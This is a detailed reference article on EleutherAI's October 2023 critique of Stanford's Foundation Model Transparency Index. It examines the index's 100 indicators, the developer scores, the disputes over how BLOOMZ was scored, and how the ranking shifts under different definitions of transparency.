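# EleutherAI's critique of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

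## What was the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and who objected to it?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) ranks AI developers by how much they disclose about their models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Eight researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), launched the first edition on 18 October 2023, and further editions followed in 2024 and 2025. For the 2023 index, they asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of ten developers and counted the yeses, and the highest total was 54.

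Eight days after the launch, four researchers with ties to open AI development published a critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and releases open models. They agreed that transparency was poor, but thought the index measured the wrong thing and put the developers who disclose most at a disadvantage.

### Why build an index?

A composite index estimates something that nobody can measure directly by combining measurements of many smaller things into one score. The United Nations ranks countries this way in its Human Development Index, and Ranking Digital Rights does the same for technology companies. The method was common in the social sciences but rare in AI when Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) adopted it in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It produces a number that a legislator or a journalist can use, but somebody has to decide which indicators to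 include, how much weight to give each one and what counts as a pass. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the results can be "reductive and overly subjective".

They took that risk because they feared AI would repeat the pattern of social media, where companies disclosed little and the public learned of the harms late. GPT-4 was their main example. OpenAI's technical report on the model gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argued that withholding such details makes it harder for businesses to know whether they can safely build on a model, for academics to use it in research and for policymakers to write sensible rules.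 The researchers also hoped to embarrass companies into disclosing more by showing them what their competitors already disclosed.

The 100 questions, which the authors call indicators, fall into three domains.

The 32 upstream indicators concern the resources that go into a model. They include whether the developer discloses the size of the training data, the wages of the people who label or write that data, and the carbon emitted in training.

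The 33 model indicators cover whether the developer discloses the model's size and architecture, whether outsiders can reproduce the evaluations of its capabilities, and whether they can get full access to it.

The remaining 35 indicators, the downstream ones, cover distribution and use. They include whether the developer says who may and may not use the model, how many people it affects, and how harmed users can seek redress.

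Every indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators cover it. Data labour and the model's downstream impact have seven each, while access to the model has three and outside access to the training data has two.

### How the team scored the developers

The team chose ten influential developers that released their models in different ways. All were established companies, so the team could score them again in later years. For each developer, it picked a flagship model, the one it judged most salient or capable. To answer questions about downstream use, the team also had to choose a distribution channel, such as Microsoft's Azure cloud service for Llama 2 or OpenAI's API for GPT-4.

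One of the ten, BLOOMZ, fitted this scheme badly because no single company made it. BLOOMZ is a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model. It came out of BigScience, a research collaboration that the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face started and led from May 2021 to May 2022. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a company they could follow over time, so they scored Hugging Face. Their text names Hugging Face, but their charts show the BigScience logo.

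Scoring then went in three steps.

The team gathered information that the developers themselves had made public by 15 September 2023. It went through company websites and ran a fixed set of Google searches for each developer. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, told Stanford HAI that if the team found nothing on an indicator, it assumed the company had not been transparent about it.

Two researchers next scored each developer on each indicator independently, recording a 0 or a 1, the source and a written justification. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator, and settled the other 148 by discussion. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most answers were no and two people who both usually answer no will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no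 better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team's kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the pairs. By a common rule of thumb, 0.67 is "substantial" agreement, but it shows only that two members of one team, working from the same definitions, usually reached the same answer. Both could still have missed the same document, and kappa doesn't measure whether the questions were good.

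Finally, the team sent each company its 100 scores with the sources and justifications, and gave it two working weeks to object using information that was public by the September cutoff. All ten replied. Eight contested specific scores, and Lazzaro (2023), in *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, identified the two that did not as Google and AI21 Labs. Together, the eight contested 70 scores and gained a net 10 points, an average of 8.75 challenges and 1.25 points each. Hugging Face was one of the eight, so it did contest some of BLOOMZ's scores before publication. The team had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders cannot see which arguments it accepted.

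Two of the scoring rules are important to what followed. The first gives a developer a point only if its documentation explicitly states the information or explicitly points to it. Vague statements do not earn the point, and neither does information in an important outside document that the documentation does not link to. The second rule generally also gives the point to a developer that says it does *not* do something. For example, a company with no channel for user feedback can score on the feedback indicator by saying that it has none.

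The second rule follows from the index's aim of scoring disclosure rather than conduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour, which gets the point for wages, while a company that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not. The rule favors developers that think to state what they do not do, because those that never think to say so get a zero even when the answer is obvious. The researchers found such statements to be very rare in practice. They also describe their scoring as generous, since they usually rounded up what they saw as half-points.

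### What the index found

The mean score was 37 out of 100. The table gives the points in each domain, calculated from the percentages that Bommasani and colleagues published. "Open" means that anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and use them to run and study the model independently.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
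|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Open | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
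| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Closed | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Closed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Lazzaro noted at the time that Titan Text, the Amazon model that scored 12, was still in private preview. On 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer scored a point. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" relied heavily on this figure as evidence that companies could disclose far more than they did without ruining their business. Developers scored lowest on downstream impact, where they earned 11% of the available points. None disclosed how many people its model affected, or in which countries and industries people used it.

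The three open developers scored higher on average than the seven closed ones in every domain. They earned 53% of the upstream points against 9%, 51% of the model points against 39%, and 49% of the downstream points against 43%. Because only three developers were open, these averages are sensitive to individual scores. Using medians, the open developers' lead on the model indicators shrinks to 48% against 45%.

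Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the project's summary page, acknowledges that most of the open developers' advantage comes from the upstream domain. Without that domain's 32 indicators, GPT-4, about which OpenAI had declined to give the most basic technical facts, moves into first place with 41 points out of 68. Llama 2 has 40, PaLM 2 has 34, and BLOOMZ has 32. Closed developers had the higher average in seven of the index's 23 smaller groups of indicators, including risks, mitigations and usage policy.

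*How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, the launch post by Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2023), acknowledged that many of the indicators were easier for closed models to satisfy. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can see what users do with it. A developer that has released the weights often cannot, and would have to get the information from whoever runs the model. Bommasani and colleagues presented the open developers' lead as more telling because of this disadvantage. Their critics concluded from the same disadvantage that the indicators were flawed.

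### The critics

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It released a large training dataset, the Pile, and then a series of language models with downloadable weights. Early in 2023 it incorporated as a non-profit research institute. It was not one of the ten developers in the index, but the index paper mentions it as an example of a developer that releases both the weights and the training data.

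The critique of 26 October 2023 has four authors:

- Nathan Lambert had just changed jobs. By the account in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert joined Hugging Face in May 2022 and started at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, in October 2023.
- Stella Biderman was EleutherAI's executive director and head of research, the posts that The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported when the group became an institute.
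- Aviya Skowron worked on policy at EleutherAI. The nearest dated record, the conference page All Things Open's *Aviya Skowdron* (2024), which misspells the surname, gives the title Head of Policy.
- SE Gyges appears in the byline without an affiliation. In the introduction to the copy on the Interconnects site, Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, described the co-authors collectively as friends from EleutherAI and the broader open machine-learning community.

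The critics were also wary of corporate secrecy. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Biderman warned of the dangers of a trend towards "secrecy and privatization", a worry close to the one that prompted the index.

The critique exists in two versions, the copy that Lambert posted and a later revision on the EleutherAI blog, and both open with the same four complaints:

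1. The index claims to measure the transparency of foundation models, but it really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product.
2. Its scorecard hides the nuance of the analysis and invites companies to chase points, with too much weight on things they can fix on paper without changing what they do.
3. It contains serious factual errors and is systematically biased against openly released models.
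4. Its authors acknowledge reasonable criticisms of their approach and then fail to engage with them.

Most of the critics' examples involve BLOOMZ, a model in which they had a stake. Both versions state that the critics had worked on the BLOOMZ project or belonged to institutions that had. According to a footnote in the EleutherAI version, four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors were at Hugging Face and three were at EleutherAI. The critics write that they tried to mention the model only where its treatment illustrated a wider fault in the index.

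The index authors also had ties to the BLOOM family of models, which they declared. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the study that guided BigScience's handling of data, which made him an author of the BLOOM paper as well. That paper has more than 350 authors, and the index team often cited it when scoring BLOOMZ. Shayne Longpre had also contributed to BLOOM, and he volunteered with the research arm of Cohere, another of the ten companies in the index. These ties make it hard to attribute BLOOMZ's treatment to ignorance of the project or hostility towards it. The two groups also knew each other. Lambert called the index authors close colleagues, and Bommasani and colleagues thank Biderman, along with more than forty others, for discussions that informed the index.

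## Did the index measure transparency or the documentation of commercial services?

The critics' first complaint is that the index scores product documentation. Their argument for this is almost the same in the copy Lambert posted and in the revision on the EleutherAI blog. On this point, the revision adds a sentence about regulators and a quoted reply from the index team.

### Transparency for what?

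The critics call transparency an extrinsic value, meaning that it matters because it serves something else, such as accountability. They take this view from the ethical charter of BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOMZ. On this view, the value of a disclosure depends entirely on what people can do with it, and adding up 100 disclosures without considering their use makes transparency "hollow". The critics also think the meaning of "transparency" changes from question to question, which allowed the index team to ask about terms of service, harm mitigations or trustworthiness tests and call all of it transparency.

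In their advice to policymakers, Bommasani and colleagues agree that transparency is "not an end in itself" and add that information is useful only if somebody can act on it. They also explain why they chose their groups of indicators. They ask about data labour because of reports of exploitative work, about computing because of its environmental impact, and about training data because of bias, privacy and copyright. It is therefore unfair to suggest that they hardly considered why transparency would be good.

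But those reasons don't affect the total. Reporting carbon emissions and offering a way to appeal against a ban each earn one point, so a score of 48 doesn't show which of these a developer did. Anyone who cares about labour conditions has to look up the seven labour indicators instead. The team published those scores, so the critics' objection applies much more to the headline number than to the data behind it.

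### Models and services

The critics think the index team failed to distinguish models from hosted model services. A model is a research artifact that its makers create once, describe in a paper and release under a licence. A hosted model service is a product that may combine several models with other processing. One company usually maintains it, and customers use it under terms of service. The critics argue that the team wrote questions suited to services and then applied them to models.

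Some of the scoring supports the critique. The index team scored Llama 2's downstream use through Azure, so it assessed Meta on Microsoft's terms of service. For BLOOMZ, it used Hugging Face's Model Hub. Points earned this way mostly reflect how well a host documents its platform.

Still, the critics go too far when they write that the index "does not even evaluate models". Sixty-five of the 100 indicators cover how a model was built or what it is and can do, and a developer can answer nearly all of them without running a service. By a rough count, 14 of the 35 downstream indicators assume an operator that deals with users directly: three on enforcing a usage policy, two on the user interface, three on user data and six on impact, from monitoring to redress. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on seven of the 14 and BLOOMZ on four, a three-point advantage for GPT-4, but BLOOMZ still finished five points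 ahead overall.

### Is writing about harm a form of transparency?

The critics also objected to the indicators on risks and mitigations, which they thought rewarded companies for writing about hypothetical harms. They asked whether a gun company becomes more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. They said this might be good practice, but nobody would learn anything about the company from it.

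This objection affects more points than the one about services. Risks and model mitigations together have 12 indicators, and GPT-4 scored on seven of them while BLOOMZ scored on none.

The analogy fits only some of the 12 indicators. Four are about whether the developer describes or demonstrates risks and mitigations, which a pamphlet could do. The other eight cover whether the developer measured things like bias or the potential for fraud and published the results, whether outsiders can repeat the measurements, and whether third parties have run their own tests or could run them. A gunmaker that published how often its safety catch fails would tell buyers something about the gun that they could not easily find out themselves.

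Four of GPT-4's seven points were for description and demonstration, so the critics are right about those four. One of the other three looks odd, because GPT-4 got the point for *reproducible* evaluations of intentional harm, such as fraud, but not the point for evaluating intentional harm at all. This may be because, under the scoring notes, a developer can earn the reproducibility point by justifying why outsiders cannot repeat its tests.

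Even the pamphlet questions are arguably worth keeping. Developers earned 62% of the points for capabilities but only 24% for risks and 26% for mitigations. Bommasani and colleagues worry that this imbalance leads people to trust the models too much. An index that left out risks and mitigations would not have shown the imbalance.

### What GPT-4's points were for

GPT-4 is the critics' main example of the index rewarding the wrong thing. It received half the points in both Methods and Model Basics, although OpenAI had disclosed what the critics called "no non-trivial details" about how it made the model.

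| Group | GPT-4 scored | GPT-4 did not score |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (4 indicators) | Stages of development; objective of each stage | Software frameworks; other dependencies |
| Model Basics (6 indicators) | Types of input; types of output; central documentation | Components; size; architecture |

The three points for Model Basics were easy to get. All ten developers scored on input and output types, including Amazon, which scored 12 in total, and eight of the ten scored on central documentation. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the input and output indicators as "very generous". The point for objectives was also easy to get, since a developer can earn it by stating the intent of each stage, such as making the model less harmful. The critics are largely right about these five disclosures, because nobody could use them to rebuild GPT-4 or check OpenAI's account of it.

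They also claim that an index made from the research community's perspective would give GPT-4 a score of 0. This is harder to defend, because OpenAI did disclose some information by naming the stages of training, while Cohere, AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon scored on none of the four Methods indicators. Disclosing a little is still more transparent than disclosing nothing, even if the difference may not impress a researcher.

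Five points are only about a tenth of GPT-4's total of 48, and the critics could have said more about the rest. GPT-4 earned 21 points in the downstream domain and another 12 on the indicators for capabilities, risks and mitigations. So 33 points, or 69% of the total, were for telling people what the product does, how it might go wrong and on what terms they may use it.

In the EleutherAI version only, the critics concede that GPT-4 would score slightly higher from a regulator's point of view than from a researcher's, but still "far lower" than 48%. They do not work out a score from either point of view.

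### Questions that do not fit a downloadable model

The critics count more than ten questions that do not apply to BLOOMZ or to any other research model released under a permissive licence. Hugging Face has no customer accounts to suspend when someone misuses a downloaded copy of BLOOMZ, so there are no suspensions to appeal. It also cannot know what fraction of its applications belongs to each market sector or how many people the model affects. The critics add that secretly monitoring users to find out would betray their trust and might be technically impossible.

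Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this. They included the downstream domain because AI affects society most directly through its use, and because earlier work on transparency had concentrated on data and models. They thought an open developer could still be fully transparent by saying clearly what it does and does not monitor, and that hosts could pass usage information back to it.

The first part of this answer is a good reason to ask the questions. If nobody knows how many people a model affects, the public lacks something important, whoever is to blame. The second part holds for only some of the questions. According to the scoring notes, a developer earns the point if it discloses that it does not enforce its usage policy, does not monitor a distribution channel or offers no redress. The notes on appeals, market sectors and the number of people affected include no such option, and the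 last of these require a "meaningful estimate", which the developer of a downloadable model cannot give. The team might still have applied its general rule of rewarding a plain "we don't do this", but a developer would not have known that from the notes.

The EleutherAI version quotes correspondence in which the index team defended this approach, saying it would award points to a developer that disclosed that it does not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers cannot foresee everything they might need to disclaim, and should not lose points when the truth is obvious. This argument is reasonable for a project that finished before the index existed, but weaker for later projects, which can read the list and add a few sentences to their documentation.

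The suggestion about hosts is also limited, because a company such as Microsoft can count how often people use Llama 2 on its own computers but knows nothing about copies running on somebody else's.

The effect on the 2023 ranking was small. No developer scored on market sectors or people affected, so these questions lowered BLOOMZ's total without putting it behind anyone. Only OpenAI and Inflection scored on appeals. Two other indicators even went the open developers' way:

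- The critics call it nonsensical to ask whether a research project tells users that they are dealing with an AI system. BLOOMZ got that point, and Claude 2 did not.
- All three open developers scored on the number of applications that depend on their model, and no closed developer did. Hugging Face shows which of the applications on its site use a given open model. Bommasani and colleagues admit that this is a poor proxy for the true number.

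Even so, the critics have the better argument about the scoring. A zero suggests that a developer withheld information, but in these cases it had none to disclose. The team could have marked such questions "not applicable" or scored the host separately, and the gap in public knowledge would still have been visible.

### Questions the critics called bad in themselves

Both versions also list questions that the critics would not ask any developer, whether or not it runs a service. Some of their objections are stronger than others.

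One indicator is whether the developer discloses a mechanism for detecting content that its model generated. The critics objected that no such mechanism was known for text, and that OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector because it did not work. They feared that developers would oversell bad tools to get the point. But a developer could also get the point by saying that it had no mechanism, so it had little reason to pretend. Only Stable Diffusion 2, an image model, scored. Under the notes, a stored copy of all outputs to compare text against also counts as a mechanism, which a hosted service can keep but the developer of a downloadable model cannot.

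The technical claim is now out of date. In October 2024 Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a watermark that slightly biases a model's word choices in a pattern that software can later detect. Google had already deployed it in its Gemini chatbot, and in 2025 it announced a detector for content with its watermarks. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to make their output, including text, detectable from August 2026. Heavy rewriting still weakens a text watermark, and anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can leave it out. A question about detection therefore makes more sense for hosted services now than it did in 2023, but not much more for a model like BLOOMZ.

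Two indicators measure whether a developer has rigorously evaluated its model's trustworthiness and whether outsiders can reproduce the evaluation. The critics were right that the field had no agreed standard for such evaluations. The team got around this by accepting any clear evaluation of qualities such as robustness, calibration or interpretability, which makes the point attainable but means that two developers can earn it for quite different tests. Only Cohere and AI21 Labs scored on reproducibility, both by using HELM, a benchmark from CRFM itself.

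The critics also objected, incorrectly, that one of the papers cited for the indicator was newer than every model in the index. The paper, *DecodingTrust*, appeared in June 2023, before Meta released Llama 2 in July.

To score on the government inquiries indicator, a developer must summarize the inquiries it has received from governments, such as requests for user data or demands to ban content. Social media companies already publish such summaries. The critics pointed out that a developer with no inquiries gets a zero unless it says it has had none, and the notes do not state that saying so would be enough. They also observed that disclosure might sometimes be illegal. Both are fair objections to the wording, but again no developer scored, so removing the indicator would not have changed the ranking.

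The critics argued that developers who rent computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used, which would put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The scores do not show that pattern. Only Meta scored on energy, and only Meta and Stability AI, a startup, scored on carbon. Google and Amazon scored on neither, although they own large cloud businesses and so had the best access to the information. A small developer may still have to estimate, but the notes require only one significant figure, and Bommasani and colleagues cite existing tools for measuring energy use and emissions.

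### How the ranking depends on the definition

The critics argue that the downstream questions mostly concern products, so the table recounts the scores without them. It also includes two other selections for comparison. The recounts are this reference's own calculations from the published scores.

| Indicators counted | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Llama 2 (54) | BLOOMZ (53) | GPT-4 (48) | Stable Diffusion 2 (47) |
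| Without downstream (65) | BLOOMZ (37) | Llama 2 (36) | Stable Diffusion 2 (29) | GPT-4 (27) |
| Without upstream (68) | GPT-4 (41) | Llama 2 (40) | PaLM 2 (34) | BLOOMZ (32) |
| Construction and access only (32) | BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 (22 each) | – | Llama 2 (20) | PaLM 2 (11) |

Without the downstream domain, the three open developers rank first to third, and GPT-4 falls to fourth as its score drops from 48% to 42%. BLOOMZ then leads Llama 2 by one point, whereas it trailed by one point in the published ranking, so one changed score could produce a tie in either ranking. There is also a separate dispute over whether the team scored BLOOMZ correctly.

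The last row is closer to what the critics mean by research transparency. It covers 32 indicators on training data and access to it, computing, methods, basic facts about the model and access to the model. That number fits the critics' estimate that a project focused on open release could score as low as 30%. GPT-4 gets 10 of the 32 points (31%) and comes fifth, behind PaLM 2. This is well below its published score but well above the zero the critics would have given it.

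GPT-4 can thus rank anywhere from first to fifth, depending on which questions count as measures of transparency. Llama 2 never ranks below third. Meta disclosed more than Amazon under all of these definitions, but whether OpenAI or Hugging Face was more transparent depends mostly on the definition.

Researchers who want to reproduce a result or check a claim need companies to disclose data, weights and evaluation procedures. Lambert's introduction to the first version defined transparency as "openness in good faith", which is close to what these researchers want. A business choosing a supplier has more use for the terms of service, the rules on user data and notice before the supplier retires a model. The critics agree that an index of such things would be extremely useful to customers, and ask only that it be labelled accurately.

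Regulators need some of the same information as researchers, because otherwise they have to take a company's word. But they also need to know who uses a model, whom it harms and what those people can do about it, and most of the index's questions about that are in the domain that the critics wanted to treat as product documentation. The index's broad definition of transparency therefore suits regulators better than the critics allow. Its single total score does not suit them, because a regulator investigating labour conditions or copyright has no use for points earned on version numbers.

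The critics also thought the index was really about corporate responsibility. Bommasani and colleagues had warned readers against that mistake, but their scoring notes do not always separate what a company discloses from what it does. The appeals point goes to a developer that provides a way to appeal, and the feedback point requires a channel "that has been implemented". A company that lacks these cannot earn the points by saying so, though the paper itself gives the example of a company that scores by admitting it has no feedback channel.

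## Were openly released models scored too low?

The critics also argued that the index team got facts wrong, even by its own definition of transparency, and that these errors lowered the scores of openly released models. As evidence, they rescored BLOOMZ, which the index had given 53 out of 100, and arrived at 87% in the copy that Lambert posted and 85% in the revision on the EleutherAI blog. Either figure would put BLOOMZ more than 30 points ahead of every other model in the index.

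Both versions link to a spreadsheet with the full rescoring, but the posts list only part of the difference. BLOOMZ scored zero on 47 indicators, so reaching 85 out of 100 means overturning 32 of those zeros. The critics say that the team misjudged BLOOMZ on some indicators, but those disputes cover at most 19. They also objected to other questions in principle, and it is unclear from the posts whether they gave BLOOMZ those points or left the questions out. If they left out ten questions as inapplicable, 85% would mean about 77 points out of 90, still 24 more than the index awarded.

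### Checking the named disputes

| Subject | The critics' complaint | BLOOMZ's published score |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the hardware | The linked paper names the owner | 0 of 1 |
| Training data | The team overlooked extensive documentation | 6 of 10, plus 2 of 2 for access |
| Usage and behaviour policies | The licence covers at least seven lost points | 1 of 8 |
| User data | BLOOMZ missed 7 of 10 related questions | 2 of 3 |
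| Wages and location of data workers (first version only) | BLOOMZ lost points for not answering | 2 of 2 |

The critics are probably right that BLOOMZ deserved the point for disclosing who owns its hardware. They point out that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper. BigScience Workshop also states, in its paper on the underlying BLOOM model, that BLOOM's computing came from a French public grant and the Jean Zay supercomputer. The scoring notes give "a national supercomputer" as an example of an acceptable answer. Five other developers, including OpenAI, earned this point. With it, BLOOMZ would have tied with Llama 2 for first place.

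The critics concluded from this case that the team apparently did not count open-access papers at all. But the team often cited the BLOOM paper when it scored BLOOMZ, so that cannot be right, and the zero looks more like an oversight than a policy.

The complaint about data is weaker. BLOOMZ scored more points on data than any other model. The four points it missed were for disclosing who created the data, its copyright status, its licence status and whether it contains personal information, and no developer scored on any of these. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that Hugging Face did important work on all four for ROOTS, BLOOM's training dataset, but not for the data that BigScience added to make BLOOMZ. Under their notes, a partial breakdown is enough for the points on copyright, licences and personal information, so a lenient scorer might have awarded those three.

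The critics' numbers on user data are hard to reproduce. Only three indicators are about protecting user data. BLOOMZ scored on two, and nobody scored on the third, which covers how outsiders can access usage data. The critics' count of seven missed out of ten fits if they added the seven indicators on downstream impact, six of which BLOOMZ missed. But those cover topics such as market sectors and redress for harm, and a developer could answer most of them without storing or selling anyone's data. Of the seven points BLOOMZ missed, competitors earned only one, for having a way to monitor use.

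### Licences and terms of service

BigScience released BLOOMZ under the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which allows open use but prohibits a list of specific uses. The critics argued that this licence already contains the answers to the questions about permitted users and model behaviours, and that BLOOMZ wrongly lost at least seven points on them. BLOOMZ scored on one of the eight indicators on usage and behaviour policies, so the seven points appear to be for the other seven indicators.

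EleutherAI concluded that the Stanford team counts corporate terms of service as transparent and open licences as not transparent. The scores don't support this. BLOOMZ earned a point for having a licence, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not. It earned another for stating permitted and prohibited uses, presumably because its licence lists them.

The critics have a reasonable case on permitted users. If anyone may accept a licence, then anyone may use the model, although the Stanford team did require explicit statements. Their case is weaker on model behaviour. Those indicators cover what the model itself may do, such as whether it should refuse certain requests, and a licence binds only the model's users. Nor does a licence normally explain how it will be enforced or how users can appeal. BLOOMZ's licence could plausibly have earned it one of the seven points.

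The critics also thought licences deserved more respect than terms of service, arguing that licences are enforceable contracts with clear terms, while terms of service are often loose and "not legally grounded". This exaggerates the difference, since terms of service are usually contracts too, and the critics themselves say that enforcement of licences is extremely rare in research. Both set out what users may do, which is the information that matters for an index of disclosure.

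### Was BLOOMZ the right model to score?

The critics called BLOOMZ an odd choice because they considered BLOOM to be BigScience's flagship. BigScience had built BLOOM to show that a large model could be developed transparently, and announced it as the first multilingual language model "trained in complete transparency". Bommasani and colleagues give no reason for preferring BLOOMZ. They may have chosen it because BigScience had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which made it more like products such as GPT-4.

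The choice lowered the score because the team did not automatically credit BLOOMZ with what BigScience had disclosed about BLOOM. Bommasani and colleagues call the problem "documentation transience": a developer changes a model substantially without updating the documentation, which then no longer fully describes the model. For example, they praise a study of BLOOM's emissions and energy consumption as excellent, but BLOOMZ scored zero on energy, carbon and broader environmental impact. They explain that nobody had disclosed the additional broader impact of turning BLOOM into BLOOMZ.

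The principle is sensible for data and safety, because fine-tuning adds new data and can change how a model behaves. It is less convincing for energy and carbon. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, and the notes require only one significant figure, so BLOOM's figures would probably have been close enough. The team also used the BLOOM paper as evidence for other indicators, so applying the principle strictly here looks arbitrary.

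If BLOOMZ got the points for hardware and permitted users, the three environmental points and the four points it missed on data, its score would rise by nine, to 62. That would put it clearly in first place, but still far below 85. Other developers' scores might also rise on review. The critics wrote that they had found similar errors for other models, but gave no examples.

The critics also objected to attributing BLOOMZ to Hugging Face. In the EleutherAI version, they argue that Hugging Face does not own BLOOMZ the way other companies own their models. They inferred that the index's real target was corporate behaviour. GENCI, the French agency that helped provide the supercomputer, reports that French public bodies also supported BigScience. Bommasani and colleagues explained the model's joint origin in their paper, but Stanford CRFM wrote only "Hugging Face's BLOOMZ" on the summary page,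 which many more people were likely to read.

### What the critics corrected

The critics made a factual error of their own in the first version. In the copy that Lambert posted, they objected that a small group of named researchers had done BLOOMZ's data work and that it would be wrong to make them disclose their salaries and locations. They also said BLOOMZ had lost points for not answering. BLOOMZ actually scored on both the wages and location indicators, and it was the only model to score on location. Under the index's notes, a developer has to name only the workers' countries, and a project that does not pay its data workers can earn the wages point by saying so.

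The EleutherAI version drops this passage, but a later sentence still refers to it as "already mentioned". The rescored total also falls by two points between the versions. That would be consistent with removing these two supposed errors, though the critics don't explain the change.

The critics openly acknowledged a different mistake, their original claim that the index did not reward the release of weights. In the revision, they noted that developers get a point for "full external model access", said they regretted the oversight, and argued instead that the index gives too little credit for weights.

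The revision is milder in tone, too. In the first version, the critics warned that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They also denied that the index's creators were independent experts. They later removed both statements and wrote instead that open-source groups were eager to help put transparency policies into practice.

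### How much should releasing a model count?

Anyone who has a model's weights can count its parameters, examine its architecture and test it for bias without relying on the developer's claims. Access to the training data allows similar checks. The index gives one point for releasing the weights and two for access to the data. The critics call these the two most fundamental questions of transparency, and together they are worth 3 points out of 100.

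In correspondence that the EleutherAI version quotes, the index team replied that releasing weights helps with six indicators. These are full access, black-box access (sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs), the protocol for granting access, versioning, the change log and the policy on retiring old versions. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though its weights were secret.

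The scores partly support each side. All three open developers earned all six points, while the seven closed developers averaged 2.6. But a closed developer with good documentation can earn five, as OpenAI did, so only one point strictly requires releasing the weights. Bommasani and colleagues had written in the paper that the release of weights, data and code "may be significantly underweighted" relative to its wider effects on transparency.

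A small change in weighting would have altered the ranking. If the three indicators counted double, BLOOMZ would pass Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 would pass GPT-4, so open developers would take the top three places. If the indicators counted five times as much, Stable Diffusion 2 would also pass Llama 2, because Meta did not release its training data.

There are reasons to limit how much credit the index gives for releasing weights. Readers can't learn from a model's weights what data workers earned or whom the model has harmed. An index that rewarded release very heavily would mostly measure whether models can be downloaded, which readers can easily find out without it.

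The European Open Source AI Index takes roughly that approach, in much more detail. It assesses 14 features of a model, five of which cover the availability of weights, data and training code. Its *BLOOMZ* entry lists BigScience as the developer and treats the base model's data and weights separately from those of the fine-tuned model. This largely avoids the argument over whether BLOOM's documentation carries over to BLOOMZ.

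The OSAI Index's notes on BLOOMZ are mostly favourable. The data and weights are available, the code is well documented, and a peer-reviewed paper with a 114-page appendix describes the fine-tuning. The shortcomings are the lack of a packaged release, the paused API and the RAIL licence's restrictions on use. The index's criteria call for licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, so the RAIL licence is a weakness there, although the critics wanted the Stanford team to reward it. The index has no criteria for wages, emissions or harm to users, so a model can do well in it and still deserve a middling score for transparency in the broader sense.

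### The statistical complaints

The critics thought that some groups of indicators were really one question with several levels, which gave those topics extra weight. They gave three examples, and the scores bear out two:

- **Data access.** The team asked separately whether outsiders can query the data and whether they can access it directly. All ten developers got the same score on both, so this was in effect one question worth two points. The double counting helped BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2, and it sits awkwardly with the critics' complaint that data access counts for too little.
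- **Unintentional harm.** Llama 2 and PaLM 2 scored both for evaluating it and for making the evaluation reproducible. Nobody else scored on either.
- **Limitations.** The three indicators cover describing limitations, demonstrating them and having third parties evaluate them. These are not levels of one answer, because Jurassic-2 and Titan Text scored on third-party evaluation without scoring on description.

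The critics add that Bommasani and colleagues never discuss this choice. They do explain that they split complex questions into parts because a yes-or-no score captures so little, but not how this affects the weighting. Bommasani and colleagues also published average scores for 13 larger groups of indicators. Giving each group equal weight puts Llama 2 at 57%, BLOOMZ at 52%, and GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 2 at 47% each, so the order at the top hardly depends on how many indicators each topic has.

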